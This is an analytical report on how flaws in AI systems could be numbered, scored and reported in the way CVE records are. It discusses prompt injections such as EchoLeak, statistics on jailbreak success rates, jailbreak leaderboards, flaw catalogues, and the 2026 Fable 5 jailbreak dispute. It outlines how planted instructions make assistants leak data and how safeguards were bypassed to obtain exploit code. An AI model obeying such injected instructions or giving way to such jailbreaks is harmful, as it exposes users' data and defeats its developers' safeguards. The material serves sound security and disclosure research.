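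A CVE record can also name a model. CIRCL lists CVE-2025-36730, a flaw that could make the coding tool Windsurf follow instructions hidden in a file name. The description specifies Windsurf version 1.10.7, the mode it was running in and the model it was using, SWE-1. The security company Tenable assigned the number, so the maker of an AI product doesn't always decide whether a flaw gets one.

### Which flaws have no name

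CVE already covers ordinary flaws in the software used to build and run models, such as a memory error in Google's TensorFlow library. It also covers AI tools that people install. Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story headlines are scarier than reality* lists several CVE numbers for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with the versions that fix them. A prompt injection in installed software can get a CVE number if it leaks data or runs an attacker's code. A flaw in the model itself can qualify if the model performs a security function, as in Face ID.

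Poisoned models are a borderline case. NVIDIA would allow numbers for some, and a downloadable weights file is easy to identify, but people may prefer to treat it as a tampered product.

Jailbreaks that only produce forbidden content generally get no CVE number, and neither do false or biased answers. Many prompt injections in hosted assistants are also left out, even when they have the same kinds of consequences as flaws in other software. Keller cites seven flaws in ChatGPT that attackers might use to leak personal data, and says such cases typically get no number. Users of a hosted assistant can therefore lose private data through a flaw that would have had a number in a product they installed themselves.

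A broader reading of "security policy" could bring jailbreaks into CVE without changing the definition. But CNAs would then have to decide, for each developer, which refusals protect people and which are like the school's homework rule. The working group's members could not agree even on easier cases. A separate authority could avoid the argument by numbering any reproducible way around a published restriction and leaving others to decide whether the restriction matters for security.

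## What does a record refer to when the model changes with every update?

An administrator who reads that Log4Shell affects Log4j 2.14.1 can check which version their machines run, install a repaired version if necessary, and use the new version number to confirm the update. Version numbers also let others test a claim later. JFrog could refute the invented SQLite flaws because it could still download the versions named in the advisories.

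Very little of this works for a hosted model. Suppose the school's homework assistant runs on one. The school can't look up which combination of weights, system prompt and classifiers answered its pupils this morning. It can't install a repair, because only its supplier or the model's provider can make one. If the pupil's trick stops working, the school won't know whether someone repaired the weakness or the trick failed that time. Once the provider replaces a component, nobody outside the company can test the pupil's original claim on the old system.

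### What an outsider can write down

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study for the AI safety research non-profit FAR.AI, tested seven hosted models from four companies through the companies' programming interfaces. It recorded each model's name, the week of the test and the reasoning level, a setting that controls how much a model deliberates before it answers. Models are generally harder to jailbreak at higher reasoning levels, so two people who try the same jailbreak on the same model on the same day may get different results if they use different reasoning levels.

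These details still don't identify the system completely, because a provider could retrain a classifier midway through a week of testing or release a change to some users before others. The date is more useful to the provider, which can look up what it was running then, if it kept records.

Providers could do better by, for example, showing a build number with each answer and changing it whenever they alter any part of the system. Outsiders could then tell whether two reports concern the same system without learning what is in it. The school's supplier would need its own build number because it writes its own system prompt. These numbers might change more than once a day, a difficulty the CVE Program's AI working group has already raised.

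If a provider offers dated versions of a model, a tester can query the same weights months later and retry the jailbreak. This helps only if the jailbreak exploits something the model learned in training, and only until the provider retires that version.

Anyone can identify an open-weight model exactly by computing a hash of its files, a short string that changes if even one weight changes. A record could list the hash along with the settings and system prompt that the finder used, so that a reader could repeat the test years later. Many people run compressed or further-trained copies, though, which have different hashes but may have inherited the flaw. A CNA could give the original and these copies one number, just as products that contain the same copied code share one CVE number.

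Open-weight models are the easiest to identify exactly, but identifying them does the least good. People who have the weights can interfere with the model directly, so they have less need of a jailbreak, and the developer can't repair their copies. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found open-weight models 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

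### Numbers for flaws in cloud services

The CVE Program has dealt with a milder form of this problem in cloud services, which providers also change without customers installing anything. Cloud companies used to publish nothing about a flaw they had fixed unless customers had to do something. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) explains that a 2019 change to the CVE rules allowed a cloud flaw to receive a number if it "requires customer or peer action to resolve". The security company Wiz has filled some of the gap with its own database of cloud flaws, which it has kept since 2022 and which listed nearly 200 by late 2024, according to Kovacs in *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities*.

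The CVE Program removed the condition in 2024. Its rules now recommend that a CNA disclose and number a flaw that could cause significant harm, or that requires anyone other than the CNA or the supplier to act or assess the risk. The CVE Program (2024) described its new technology-neutral approach as "Open season on cloud! And AI! Anything!" in notes from a workshop that October.

In *Toward greater transparency* (2024), Microsoft announced that it would assign CVE numbers to critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers don't need to do anything. It argued that openness would help it and its partners learn from such flaws. It let customers filter its security notices by whether they need to act, since some wouldn't want to spend time on the others. Kovacs reports that Google Cloud adopted a similar policy later that year, and that Amazon Web Services also assigns CVE numbers to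 cloud flaws.

These records carry the tag "exclusively-hosted-service". The CVE Program requires it when all known affected products exist only as fully hosted services, and forbids it when the flaw also affects products that customers run themselves. Microsoft and Google Cloud, however, announced that they would use the tag to show that customers don't need to act. The two meanings differ because a flaw in a hosted service might still require customers to change a password or check their logs. Readers therefore can't be sure which meaning the CNA intended.

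Google Cloud has used patch dates in place of version numbers. CVE-2026-4644 is a flaw in Integration Connectors, a cloud service, that let a logged-in user take over a customer's project. GCVE's *CVE-2026-4644* (2026), a copy of the record, lists the affected versions as all those before "2025-12-11", the day Google patched the service. Google Cloud also used a date this way in a security bulletin for a critical flaw it patched on 11 September 2026. The CVE rules allow this, and AI providers could do the same because they know when they changed a component.

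The Integration Connectors record also shows what can go wrong with this method. Its range of affected versions starts at "0" instead of a date, so a customer can't work out how long the service was exposed. The hosted-service tag is missing. Google published the record on 4 September 2026, almost nine months after the repair.

A developer could replace its latest AI model several times during a nine-month delay. When Timm and colleagues began testing in the week of 29 June 2026, OpenAI's latest public model was GPT-5.5. Two weeks later they tested its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol. By mid-November the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, where the security company Gray Swan publishes the results of its own safety tests, had results for GPT-6.2 Astra.

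OpenAI excludes jailbreaks and, unlike the cloud companies, generally does not reserve CVE numbers for "server-side issues", meaning flaws it can fix on its own computers. The server-side policy doesn't break the rule about significant harm, which is only a recommendation. It is harder to reconcile with the ban on deciding a case solely by the type of technology, though "generally" leaves room for exceptions. Under these policies, a serious data leak in a Microsoft assistant would get a number, but a similar leak in ChatGPT might not.

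### EchoLeak

In January 2025 the security firm Aim Labs reported a prompt injection, known as EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes it as a variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. The attacker plants instructions that get the assistant to put private data into a web link, which can carry the data to the attacker. Microsoft had already rolled out a fix when it published a record for the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, on 11 June 2025.

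The table is based on GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), which reproduces the record alongside data from the NVD.

| What a reader might want to know | What the record contains |
|---|---|
| Which product is affected? | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
| Which versions? | A hyphen |
| Which AI model was Copilot using? | Nothing |
| How does the attack work? | A one-sentence description, a general CWE type for injection flaws, and a link to Aim Labs' account |
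| Is there a fix? | A link labelled "patch", and a code for "official fix" in Microsoft's severity score |
| When did the fix take effect? | Nothing |
| Do customers have to act? | The hosted-service tag |

The record gives Copilot's version as a hyphen, which in the naming scheme for products means that a version number doesn't apply. But it lists Copilot as affected with no end point, so a scanner, or a person reading it literally, would treat every Copilot customer as still exposed. Microsoft last changed its part of the record in February 2026, at least eight months after the fix, and left the hyphen in place. The NVD's copy of Microsoft's severity score omits the code for "official fix".

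Other databases have supplied the missing date. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-25212* (2025) lists all versions before a May 2025 fix as affected. Rescana's *CVE-2025-32711 Zero-Click EchoLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* dates the fix to May 2026. Rescana must be wrong, because Willison wrote in June 2025 that the fix was already out, but a reader couldn't tell this from the record. Microsoft could have prevented the confusion by including a single date, as Google Cloud does.

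A Copilot customer can verify very little about the flaw. They can confirm that Microsoft accepts it was real, and they can read Aim Labs' account. They could also try the attack on their own Copilot, but if it failed, they wouldn't know whether Microsoft had fixed the underlying weakness, a filter had recognised the published example, or the attempt had failed by chance. They can't test Copilot as it was in January 2025 to find out whether their own settings would have exposed them.

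Severity is also hard to check from outside. Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 and the NVD scored it 7.5. They disagreed about whether the harm spreads beyond Copilot and whether an attacker could alter data as well as read it.

A CVE-style number can still keep flaws in hosted AI products apart, as CVE's founders intended, even when customers can't tell from the record whether they are affected. In October 2025 Microsoft published another record with the same title, "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability", and again a hyphen for the version. GCVE's *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists a different weakness type and a different product, Copilot in Word. Without the two numbers, people could easily mistake one flaw for the other.

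### Jailbreaks that work some of the time

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same input can get a refusal on one try and a full answer on the next. A jailbreak therefore has a success rate, and a tester who sees it fail once can't conclude that it no longer works.

Suppose a jailbreak succeeds at a constant rate p and each try is independent of the others. The chance that n tries all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the highest rate still reasonably consistent with n failures, known as the 95% upper bound. After 20 failures and no successes, the bound is about 14%.

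| Failures in a row, with no success | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | Almost 100% |
| 59 | 5% | 99% |
| 299 | 1% | 63% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 10% |

A tester therefore needs 299 failures in a row to show that the rate is below 1%. Even at 1%, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and a simple program can automate the attempts. If a provider closes a report after 20 failed attempts, the jailbreak may still be useful to a patient attacker.

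The same arithmetic can lead a provider to reject a genuine report. If a jailbreak works 5% of the time and the provider tries it ten times, there is a 60% chance that every try will fail. A record that says how often the jailbreak worked, such as in 1 of 20 tries, would help the provider decide how many times to try it.

A tester also has to decide whether each answer counts as a success, and usually uses another AI model to judge hundreds of answers. Timm and colleagues compared their automated judge with human labels on 600 answers. It missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attempts. At that miss rate, a tester would need 391 answers with none flagged, instead of 299, to rule out a 1% success rate. But a run with no flags would be very unlikely even if the jailbreak had stopped working entirely, because the judge would wrongly flag about seven of every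 299 answers, and a person would have to read those.

Tries aren't fully independent. The provider might change something halfway through the test, or block the tester's account after noticing repeated attempts, and later failures would then be weak evidence about the jailbreak. The success rate also depends on what the user asks for. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak "universal" if it works on more than 75% of the harmful requests in a subject area, such as cyberattacks. This is a rate across different requests, not across repeated tries of the same request. A record should make clear which rate it gives.

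### Do old jailbreaks survive an update?

Timm and colleagues gathered jailbreak techniques from research papers, code repositories and online forums, but rarely used the published wording. They expected exact copies to be less effective because providers patch widely circulated prompts, whereas the underlying mechanism can work again in a new form. Their adapted versions succeeded against two of the four latest models they tested. A record might therefore apply to successive releases if it names the mechanism rather than an exact prompt, which could be out of date within weeks.

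They also tested successive versions of Grok, made by SpaceXAI, about two weeks apart. Ten of the jailbreaks that an experienced tester had assembled by hand were universal for biological requests on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. The update evidently brought no improvement in the other four subject areas, where the newer model had about as many universal jailbreaks as the older one or more. A random search also found more on the newer model overall.

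The result for biology means that no jailbreak in the set worked on more than 75% of the biological requests. Some may still work on a few of them, so someone who found a particular jailbreak can't conclude even from this result that it has stopped working. In the other areas, similar totals could come from different sets of successful jailbreaks.

Davies reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, although the UK AI Security Institute could still jailbreak every system it tested. In a more recent public contest, held by Gray Swan in November 2026, participants also broke every model, but they succeeded in only 0.3% of attempts on the most resistant one, compared with 11.4% on the least resistant.

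Little published evidence shows whether a repaired jailbreak later returns, because these tests didn't follow individual repairs through later releases. A jailbreak could plausibly return if a provider loosened a classifier to reduce false refusals, or replaced the weights with newly trained ones that handle an old trick badly. Ordinary software has a similar problem when a new version brings back an old fault.

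A small test can also make a jailbreak seem to have returned. Suppose the school's supplier tries the pupil's trick 20 times in September and it never works. In November it works on 3 of 20 tries, and the supplier suspects that an update has undone the repair. But if the true success rate had been 8% all along, the trick would fail 20 times in a row about 19% of the time, and would succeed three or more times in 20 about 21% of the time. The supplier would need many more tries to know whether anything had changed.

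### Testing every release

Standing tests can avoid some of these problems. The tester runs the same set of attacks on each new release and publishes the results under the model's name, rather than asking whether an old report still applies.

FAR.AI's test uses 67 techniques. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request, and the others modify or follow up an attack. The techniques can form more than 100 million valid combinations, so Timm and colleagues sampled 1,000 at random and had an experienced tester assemble another 500. They wrote 360 harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives and cyberattacks. To save money, they tried each combination on a few requests first, then tested only the promising combinations on the full set.

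| Model, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 assembled by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The differences between models are large enough to matter to a buyer or a regulator. But the zeros don't prove that no universal jailbreak exists. By the formula above, no successes among 1,000 random combinations leaves an upper bound of 0.3%. If the sample represents the whole set, about 300,000 of the 100 million combinations could still be universal jailbreaks. The test also excluded attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which can be particularly effective against the most resistant models. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026),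 calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of developers' training data. It reports the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For requests about chemical weapons, the chance was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, it was 2.9% and 6.2%, respectively. Gray Swan has published chemical and biological weapons scores for 54 models.

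It finds new attacks through public contests. In the November 2026 contest, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 157,308 (2.8%) succeeded. Only 1,179 of the participants succeeded at all. Success rates therefore depend on the attacker's skill as well as on the model, and a provider's failure to reproduce a jailbreak may partly reflect the skill of the person who tried.

MLCommons, a consortium that develops tests for AI systems, has published a method for designing jailbreak tests, but the release doesn't score any models. The method sorts each attack into exactly one category according to how it manipulates the model. Testers run every request with and without the attack to measure how much difference the attack makes. MLCommons also wants the code that generates attacks to be open to audit, so that others can reproduce the tests. It advises testers to check the automated judge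 separately for each type of attack, because an average can hide types that the judge handles poorly. FAR.AI's judge was similarly uneven across subject areas, missing 33% of real jailbreaks in biology and 11.4% in cyber.

Someone who has reported a particular jailbreak can't learn from any of these scores whether it still works. Suppose a researcher reports a jailbreak of the school's assistant, and the underlying model's next release gets a much better score. The score is an average over many attacks, and this one might not be among them. If the test items are private, the researcher can't check. FAR.AI also tests models directly through their programming interfaces, without the school's system prompt or any classifier its supplier has added. A bad score would be just as inconclusive, since the supplier might have blocked this jailbreak but not many others.

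The researcher needs someone to run that jailbreak again on the school's assistant. A numbering authority could arrange this by storing the prompt, the requests it was tested on and the rule for judging success. The number would refer to a fixed test, and the record would list dated results for each release instead of a range of affected versions. However, a provider could train its model to refuse the stored prompt but leave the jailbreak's mechanism working, so testers would have to keep writing new versions of the attack.

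## What do existing catalogues and report forms for AI flaws record?

Several organisations already catalogue AI flaws or collect reports of them. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), run by a US non-profit called the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, is the closest to CVE in form. It covers any company's models and gives each entry a number, such as AVID-2026-R0061.

### What AVID numbers

AVID has two kinds of entry. A "vulnerability" describes a recurring way in which AI systems fail, and AVID modelled this kind of entry on a CVE record. A "report" describes one occurrence of a failure, with evidence. AVID started with 13 vulnerabilities and 5 reports. Early entries ranged from the evasion of Proofpoint's email filter (AVID-2023-V009), which also has a CVE number, to a security robot that ended up in a fountain (AVID-2022-V008).

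AVID's *Database* lists 40 vulnerabilities and about 740 reports, all but 33 of them numbered in 2026. The newest reports date from 17 March 2026, but AVID planned to add more every week or two, so the total may now be higher.

This total is not a count of separate flaws. The first 58 reports for 2026 cover flaws that already had CVE numbers. Many others come from garak, an open-source scanner that runs a series of tests on a language model. AVID gives each test its own number, so the tests of one model, Liquid AI's LFM2-24B-A2B, account for 88 entries. Their titles give the model and the test, but not whether the model failed. AVID classes them as "measurements" and uses "detection" only for measurements that a threshold or statistical test marks as critical.

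AVID has stopped adding vulnerability entries for now. Majumdar explains in *What's New in AVID* that the field hasn't agreed on what an AI vulnerability is, so every new submission becomes a report. Two reports of the same jailbreak can therefore have different numbers, with no new vulnerability entry to connect them.

### What a model's owner can do with an entry

AVID-2026-R0061 describes a jailbreak that affects several companies' models. The entry gives the tactic's name, three sentences on how it works, and a table of test scores (AVID, 2026). The table lists each score with the "temperature", a setting that controls how random the model's output is. A similar entry, R0067, lists more than a dozen affected products, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3, from at least six companies (AVID, 2026).

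OpenAI's staff could use such an entry to write their own prompts based on the described tactic and try them on current models. But they would have trouble finding out what the original tester did. The entry lists products without dated versions, and only one name, "GPT-o3 mini-high", includes a reasoning level. The table of scores has no column for the number of tries behind each score.

The date of an entry doesn't help much either. Of 66 consecutive AVID entries for jailbreaks and prompt injections, 60 are dated 19 February 2026, which is probably when AVID received or imported them as a batch, not when each jailbreak worked.

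Someone who runs their own copy of Llama 3.3 could repeat the test if they had the exact prompt and settings, because the model's weights haven't changed since. A business that uses GPT-4o might add a filter for the tactic, but it would have to ask OpenAI whether the jailbreak still works. R0067 ends with the report type, an anonymous credit, the date and a version number (presumably of AVID's own format). None of these fields covers a response from the developers.

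Some entries are even less informative. AVID-2025-R0001 concerns an application that gives users the answer to a maths problem, "violating existing controls", but the entry's title doesn't name the application. The pupil got the school's homework assistant to do almost exactly the same thing.

### 0DIN

The scores in R0061 come from 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty platform for AI. 0DIN passes reports to the affected developers and keeps its own catalogue. The entry *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Interactive Lab Worksheet" Tactic*, for example, has a long case identifier and a two-sentence public summary that refers to "multiple models" without naming them. Customers of 0DIN's threat feed also get the full prompts, variants of them, and signatures for detecting the attack.

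Those customers therefore have much of what the AVID entry lacks. A model's owner could run the original prompts, and a business could add the signatures to its filters. 0DIN also publishes some full reports, including *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Hex Recipe Book" Tactic*, which it released because it had contributed a test for this jailbreak to garak and to PyRIT, Microsoft's scanner.

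AVID lists a jailbreak under the same title, with the number AVID-2026-R0060. The jailbreak therefore has a 0DIN case identifier, an AVID number and a test in two scanners. MITRE faced the same problem of one flaw having several names in 1998. The shared title makes these records easy to match, but if another catalogue's contributors found the jailbreak independently, they would probably give it a different title.

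### The AI Incident Database and MITRE ATLAS

The AI Incident Database (AIID) records events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did, mostly from news reports. In March 2026 it held 1,366 incidents, supported by 5,499 reports, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026). Examples include a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian and a wrongful arrest based partly on facial recognition.

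An entry in the AI Incident Database (AIID) has an identifier, a title, a description and a date. It also names the system, the organisation that was using it and the people harmed. Editors can add classifications, such as the cause of the failure, but Krawczyk and colleagues found that most entries lack them. An entry describes what a failure did to people, but the core fields don't cover the model's version or how to repeat the failure. A jailbreak that a tester reports before anyone misuses it isn't an incident, though AIID has a separate category, "issue", for harm that people only anticipate.

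MITRE also maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the methods attackers use against AI systems. It groups them by the stage of an attack, from gathering information about a model to stealing data or disrupting the system. Its case studies show how attackers or researchers combined these methods. Unlike ATLAS, AVID also covers failures that nobody caused on purpose.

Many separate jailbreaks can use the same ATLAS method, so ATLAS is closer to CWE, the list of weakness types, than to CVE. A developer could use ATLAS to plan tests, and two companies could use it to describe an attack in the same terms, but not to check that they were discussing the same jailbreak.

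### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure

In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) propose a process for disclosing "flaws", which they define as unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope. This term avoids the argument over what counts as a vulnerability. They point out that CVE's usual definition of a vulnerability leaves out biased answers and many other failures people want to report.

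The developer states the model's intent and scope in a model card, a public document about what the model is for and how well it works. Under "intent", the developer describes the model's purpose and, where possible, sets measurable targets. Under "scope", the developer lists the model's limits, including known problems that the developer can't or won't fix within a year. If the developer of an image generator promises pictures suitable for children, an unsuitable picture contradicts the card. If the developer of a language model warns in its card that the model has no protections and that prompt injections are out of scope, nobody can report a prompt injection as a flaw.

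The card should cover the whole system. For example, a language model's card might list hate speech as a possible output, while the card for the finished product includes a promise that a separate filter blocks it. The school's supplier could likewise promise that its assistant won't give finished answers. The pupil's trick would then be a flaw, whether or not a homework rule is a security policy.

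This approach gives developers a lot of control, since one sentence in the card can exclude every jailbreak. Cattell and colleagues suggest that developers should have to add a use to the card once enough people have adopted it, but they don't specify how many. This requirement would help when people use a model in unforeseen ways, but it might not stop a developer from excluding a problem it knows about.

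They ask for statistical evidence because everyone expects AI models to make some mistakes. Suppose a developer promises that its malware detector misses no more than 10% of malicious programs, and a tester submits 50 that it missed. If the tester tried 500 malicious programs, the detector stayed within the promised limit. If it missed 90 of the 500, it almost certainly broke the promise, provided the tester didn't pick programs that were especially hard to detect. A reader who saw only the missed programs, without the total tested, couldn't tell whether the promise was broken.

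A reporter may submit a single example, though the developer can reject it on statistical grounds or ask for more data. Some outputs are so unacceptable that one example is enough. For a spam filter, Cattell and colleagues see little use in a list of missed emails but do see value in an easily repeated way to get past the filter. A jailbreak is similar to that kind of bypass, so the most useful evidence would be how often it works.

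The process has three stages:

1. The developer checks whether the examples support the claim.
2. If they do, it decides whether the behaviour contradicts the model card.
3. If the developer rejects the report for any reason, the reporter can appeal to an independent panel, which may examine confidential data from the developer.

The order is much the same as in the CVE Program, but the panel would settle a different kind of dispute, such as whether the reporter's examples are a fair sample of the model's behaviour.

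Cattell and colleagues would call the accepted entries "Common Flaws and Exposures". The system would store the examples and retest them periodically, because a flaw may return in a later version. This is close to the fixed test with dated results that a jailbreak record would need. But Cattell and colleagues also want developers to add the examples to their training data, which would make a passed retest less informative.

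Cattell and colleagues planned a trial of the process at the 2024 DEF CON hacker conference. Participants received model cards and wrote statistical reports, and an independent panel settled disputes. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) later concluded that the trial showed the approach was feasible at scale. That judgement isn't fully independent, since Avijit Ghosh is a lead author of both papers.

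### Twelve ways to report an AI flaw

Longpre and colleagues also compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. These included forms from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, AVID, ATLAS, AIID and 0DIN, as well as government and university forms for security problems. Between June and August 2025 they consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine who worked for AI developers and 14 academic researchers.

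The forms vary greatly in length. OpenAI's form on the bug bounty site Bugcrowd has 7 fields, 4 of them required, while the ATLAS form has 53, 15 of them required. Longer forms don't always collect more kinds of information. The ATLAS form covers 19 of the kinds that Longpre and colleagues looked for, while a scheme from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, covers 21 with 29 fields.

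Most of the forms either have a field for only the model's name or leave further details to a free-text box. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they also need to know the model's version, how the user accessed it and where the user was, since location can affect which laws apply. A report about "Claude", for example, might concern any of several models, with or without extended reasoning, on Anthropic's website or inside another company's product. Most reporters could easily supply some of these details if the forms had fields for them.

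Many AI researchers didn't know about the companies' reporting routes. Those who did often couldn't tell which to use, or whether anyone else would see the report. Only 3 of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports, and 8 have a process for sharing reports with other organisations. Someone who finds a jailbreak like R0067 might have to complete a separate form for each of the six or more companies whose products it affects.

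### One report, several recipients

In response, Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source web form that produces one report for many recipients. It accepts any AI flaw, whether or not the flaw has caused harm. Their definition of a flaw resembles the second half of CVE's definition of a vulnerability, but it covers violations of policies on safety or other undesirable effects as well as security.

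The form opens with three yes-or-no questions. The first two are whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could use it maliciously. These two answers determine which questions follow, so a person reporting an accident doesn't have to fill in fields about attackers. The third is whether the flaw involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing evidence of such a flaw can be a crime, so if the answer is yes, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities instead of accepting the report.

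Only 6 fields are required, but a reporter can fill in up to 30. This was a compromise, because the people who file reports wanted a short form and the people who receive them wanted detail. The optional information includes steps to reproduce the flaw, statistical evidence and a session identifier. A provider could use the session identifier to find the conversation in its logs and perhaps work out which weights and classifiers it was running at the time, which outsiders couldn't do themselves.

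A report can be vague even when the form is good. Longpre and colleagues include a sample report on an attack that extracts part of a model's weights. It lists the system as "OpenAI (ChatGPT, API, Playground)" and the version as "GPT-3.5-Turbo". The system entry combines three access routes, although developers had asked for them separately.

When the report is finished, the reporter can download it and send it themselves, or choose recipients from a list of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the reporter's answers and sends the report through each recipient's API or official email address, but doesn't store reports centrally. It can also convert the report to the formats of AVID and other recipients, and fill in CVE-style fields for ordinary security flaws.

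FLARE-AI gives each report an identifier, but it isn't a numbering authority. If two people report the same jailbreak, their reports get different identifiers, and no one at FLARE-AI decides whether they match. Security researchers warned that reports with slightly different prompts could flood the system, and suggested that software compare their meaning. An authority could accept FLARE-AI reports, but someone there would have to decide which ones should share a number.

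Several organisations have agreed to receive FLARE-AI reports, but Longpre and colleagues give no figures for its use since the release. Their evidence comes from sessions in which security researchers used prototypes to report real flaws they had found earlier. The team fixed practical problems that these sessions revealed, such as confusing terms and missing "unknown" options. They leave it to future research to measure whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster responses.

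### The schemes compared

| Scheme | What one entry covers | How it identifies the system | Steps to reproduce | Outside links | Who checks it | Is its status updated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVID | One observed failure or test result | Usually a product or model name | A short account of the method in jailbreak entries | References, such as a model's web page | AVID | Jailbreak entry R0067 has a report date but no repair date |
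| MITRE ATLAS | A method of attack, or a case study | The target, in case studies | The sequence of methods used | Published accounts of the attack | MITRE | Case studies describe past attacks |
| AI Incident Database | An event involving harm or near-harm | The system and the organisation using it | Not among the core fields | Mostly news reports | The database's editors | Editors can add later reports, but the core fields don't cover repairs |
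| 0DIN | One jailbreak or similar attack | "Multiple models" in some public summaries | Full prompts for customers, and sometimes for everyone | Open-source tests for some entries | 0DIN, which runs its own tests | Not in the public summaries |
| Coordinated Flaw Disclosure (proposed) | Behaviour that contradicts a model card | The developer, the system and its model card | Sample inputs and outputs | The model card | The developer, then a panel on appeal | Yes, through repeated tests |
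| FLARE-AI | One person's report | Product and version, with an optional session identifier | Optional | The developer's page about the model, in the sample report | Each recipient | Recipients can send updates if they connect their systems |

How closely AVID checks entries may vary. It describes its submissions as "vetted and curated", but the 88 results for a single model all have the same date, so staff seem unlikely to have examined each one closely.

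### Why none has become the common reference

AVID has lacked submissions. Krawczyk and colleagues counted only ten reports, from 2022 to 2025, before its relaunch, and concluded that it needed more contributors. Majumdar writes that almost all the early submitters struggled with the long form, and AVID now has a tool that drafts a report from a web address. The hundreds of reports added since then came largely from scanners and other databases, so they don't show that more people are reporting flaws. More submissions alone wouldn't be enough, though. AIID has thousands of reports but isn't designed to identify a jailbreak that hasn't harmed anyone.

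Scope is the main limitation of AIID and ATLAS. A developer's own form is also too narrow, since it normally covers only that company's products. But AVID and 0DIN already list jailbreaks of many companies' models, so narrow scope can't explain why neither has become the standard for jailbreaks. CVE succeeded with a narrow scope that excluded most kinds of software failure, but people in security broadly agreed on what belonged in the list. No such agreement exists for AI flaws. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky et al., 2026) concludes that people still need clear standards for classifying AI weaknesses and fitting them into existing systems.

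The largest obstacle is probably that developers don't participate. With CVE, the company that fixes a flaw often writes its record and can include the fix. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the same flaw could affect the competitors too. AVID can number a jailbreak of GPT-4o without OpenAI's help, but it can't find out which classifiers were running at the time or whether OpenAI has since changed them.

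OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped design FLARE-AI, which suggests they see some value in better reports. But receiving a private report commits them to little. A shared number would be useful to outsiders only if the companies also acknowledged it publicly and reported what they had changed.

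## How should the severity of a jailbreak be scored?

People who look up a jailbreak in a catalogue will want to know how serious it is. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about the severity of one jailbreak, and they had no common scale for comparing their views.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted organisations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

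Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. Herrera and Nolan report in *The week that changed AI* (2026) that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised it on 11 June, during a call with White House officials about something else, and then spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The next day the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. That evening the Commerce Department imposed export controls that required Anthropic to get approval before letting any foreign national use either model, even inside the US. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

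Anthropic described Amazon's finding as a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It later found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The 99% figure doesn't show how well the classifier stops variations on the technique.

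Two outside specialists largely agreed with Anthropic. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who said the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Alex Stamos, who had spoken to technical staff involved, said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

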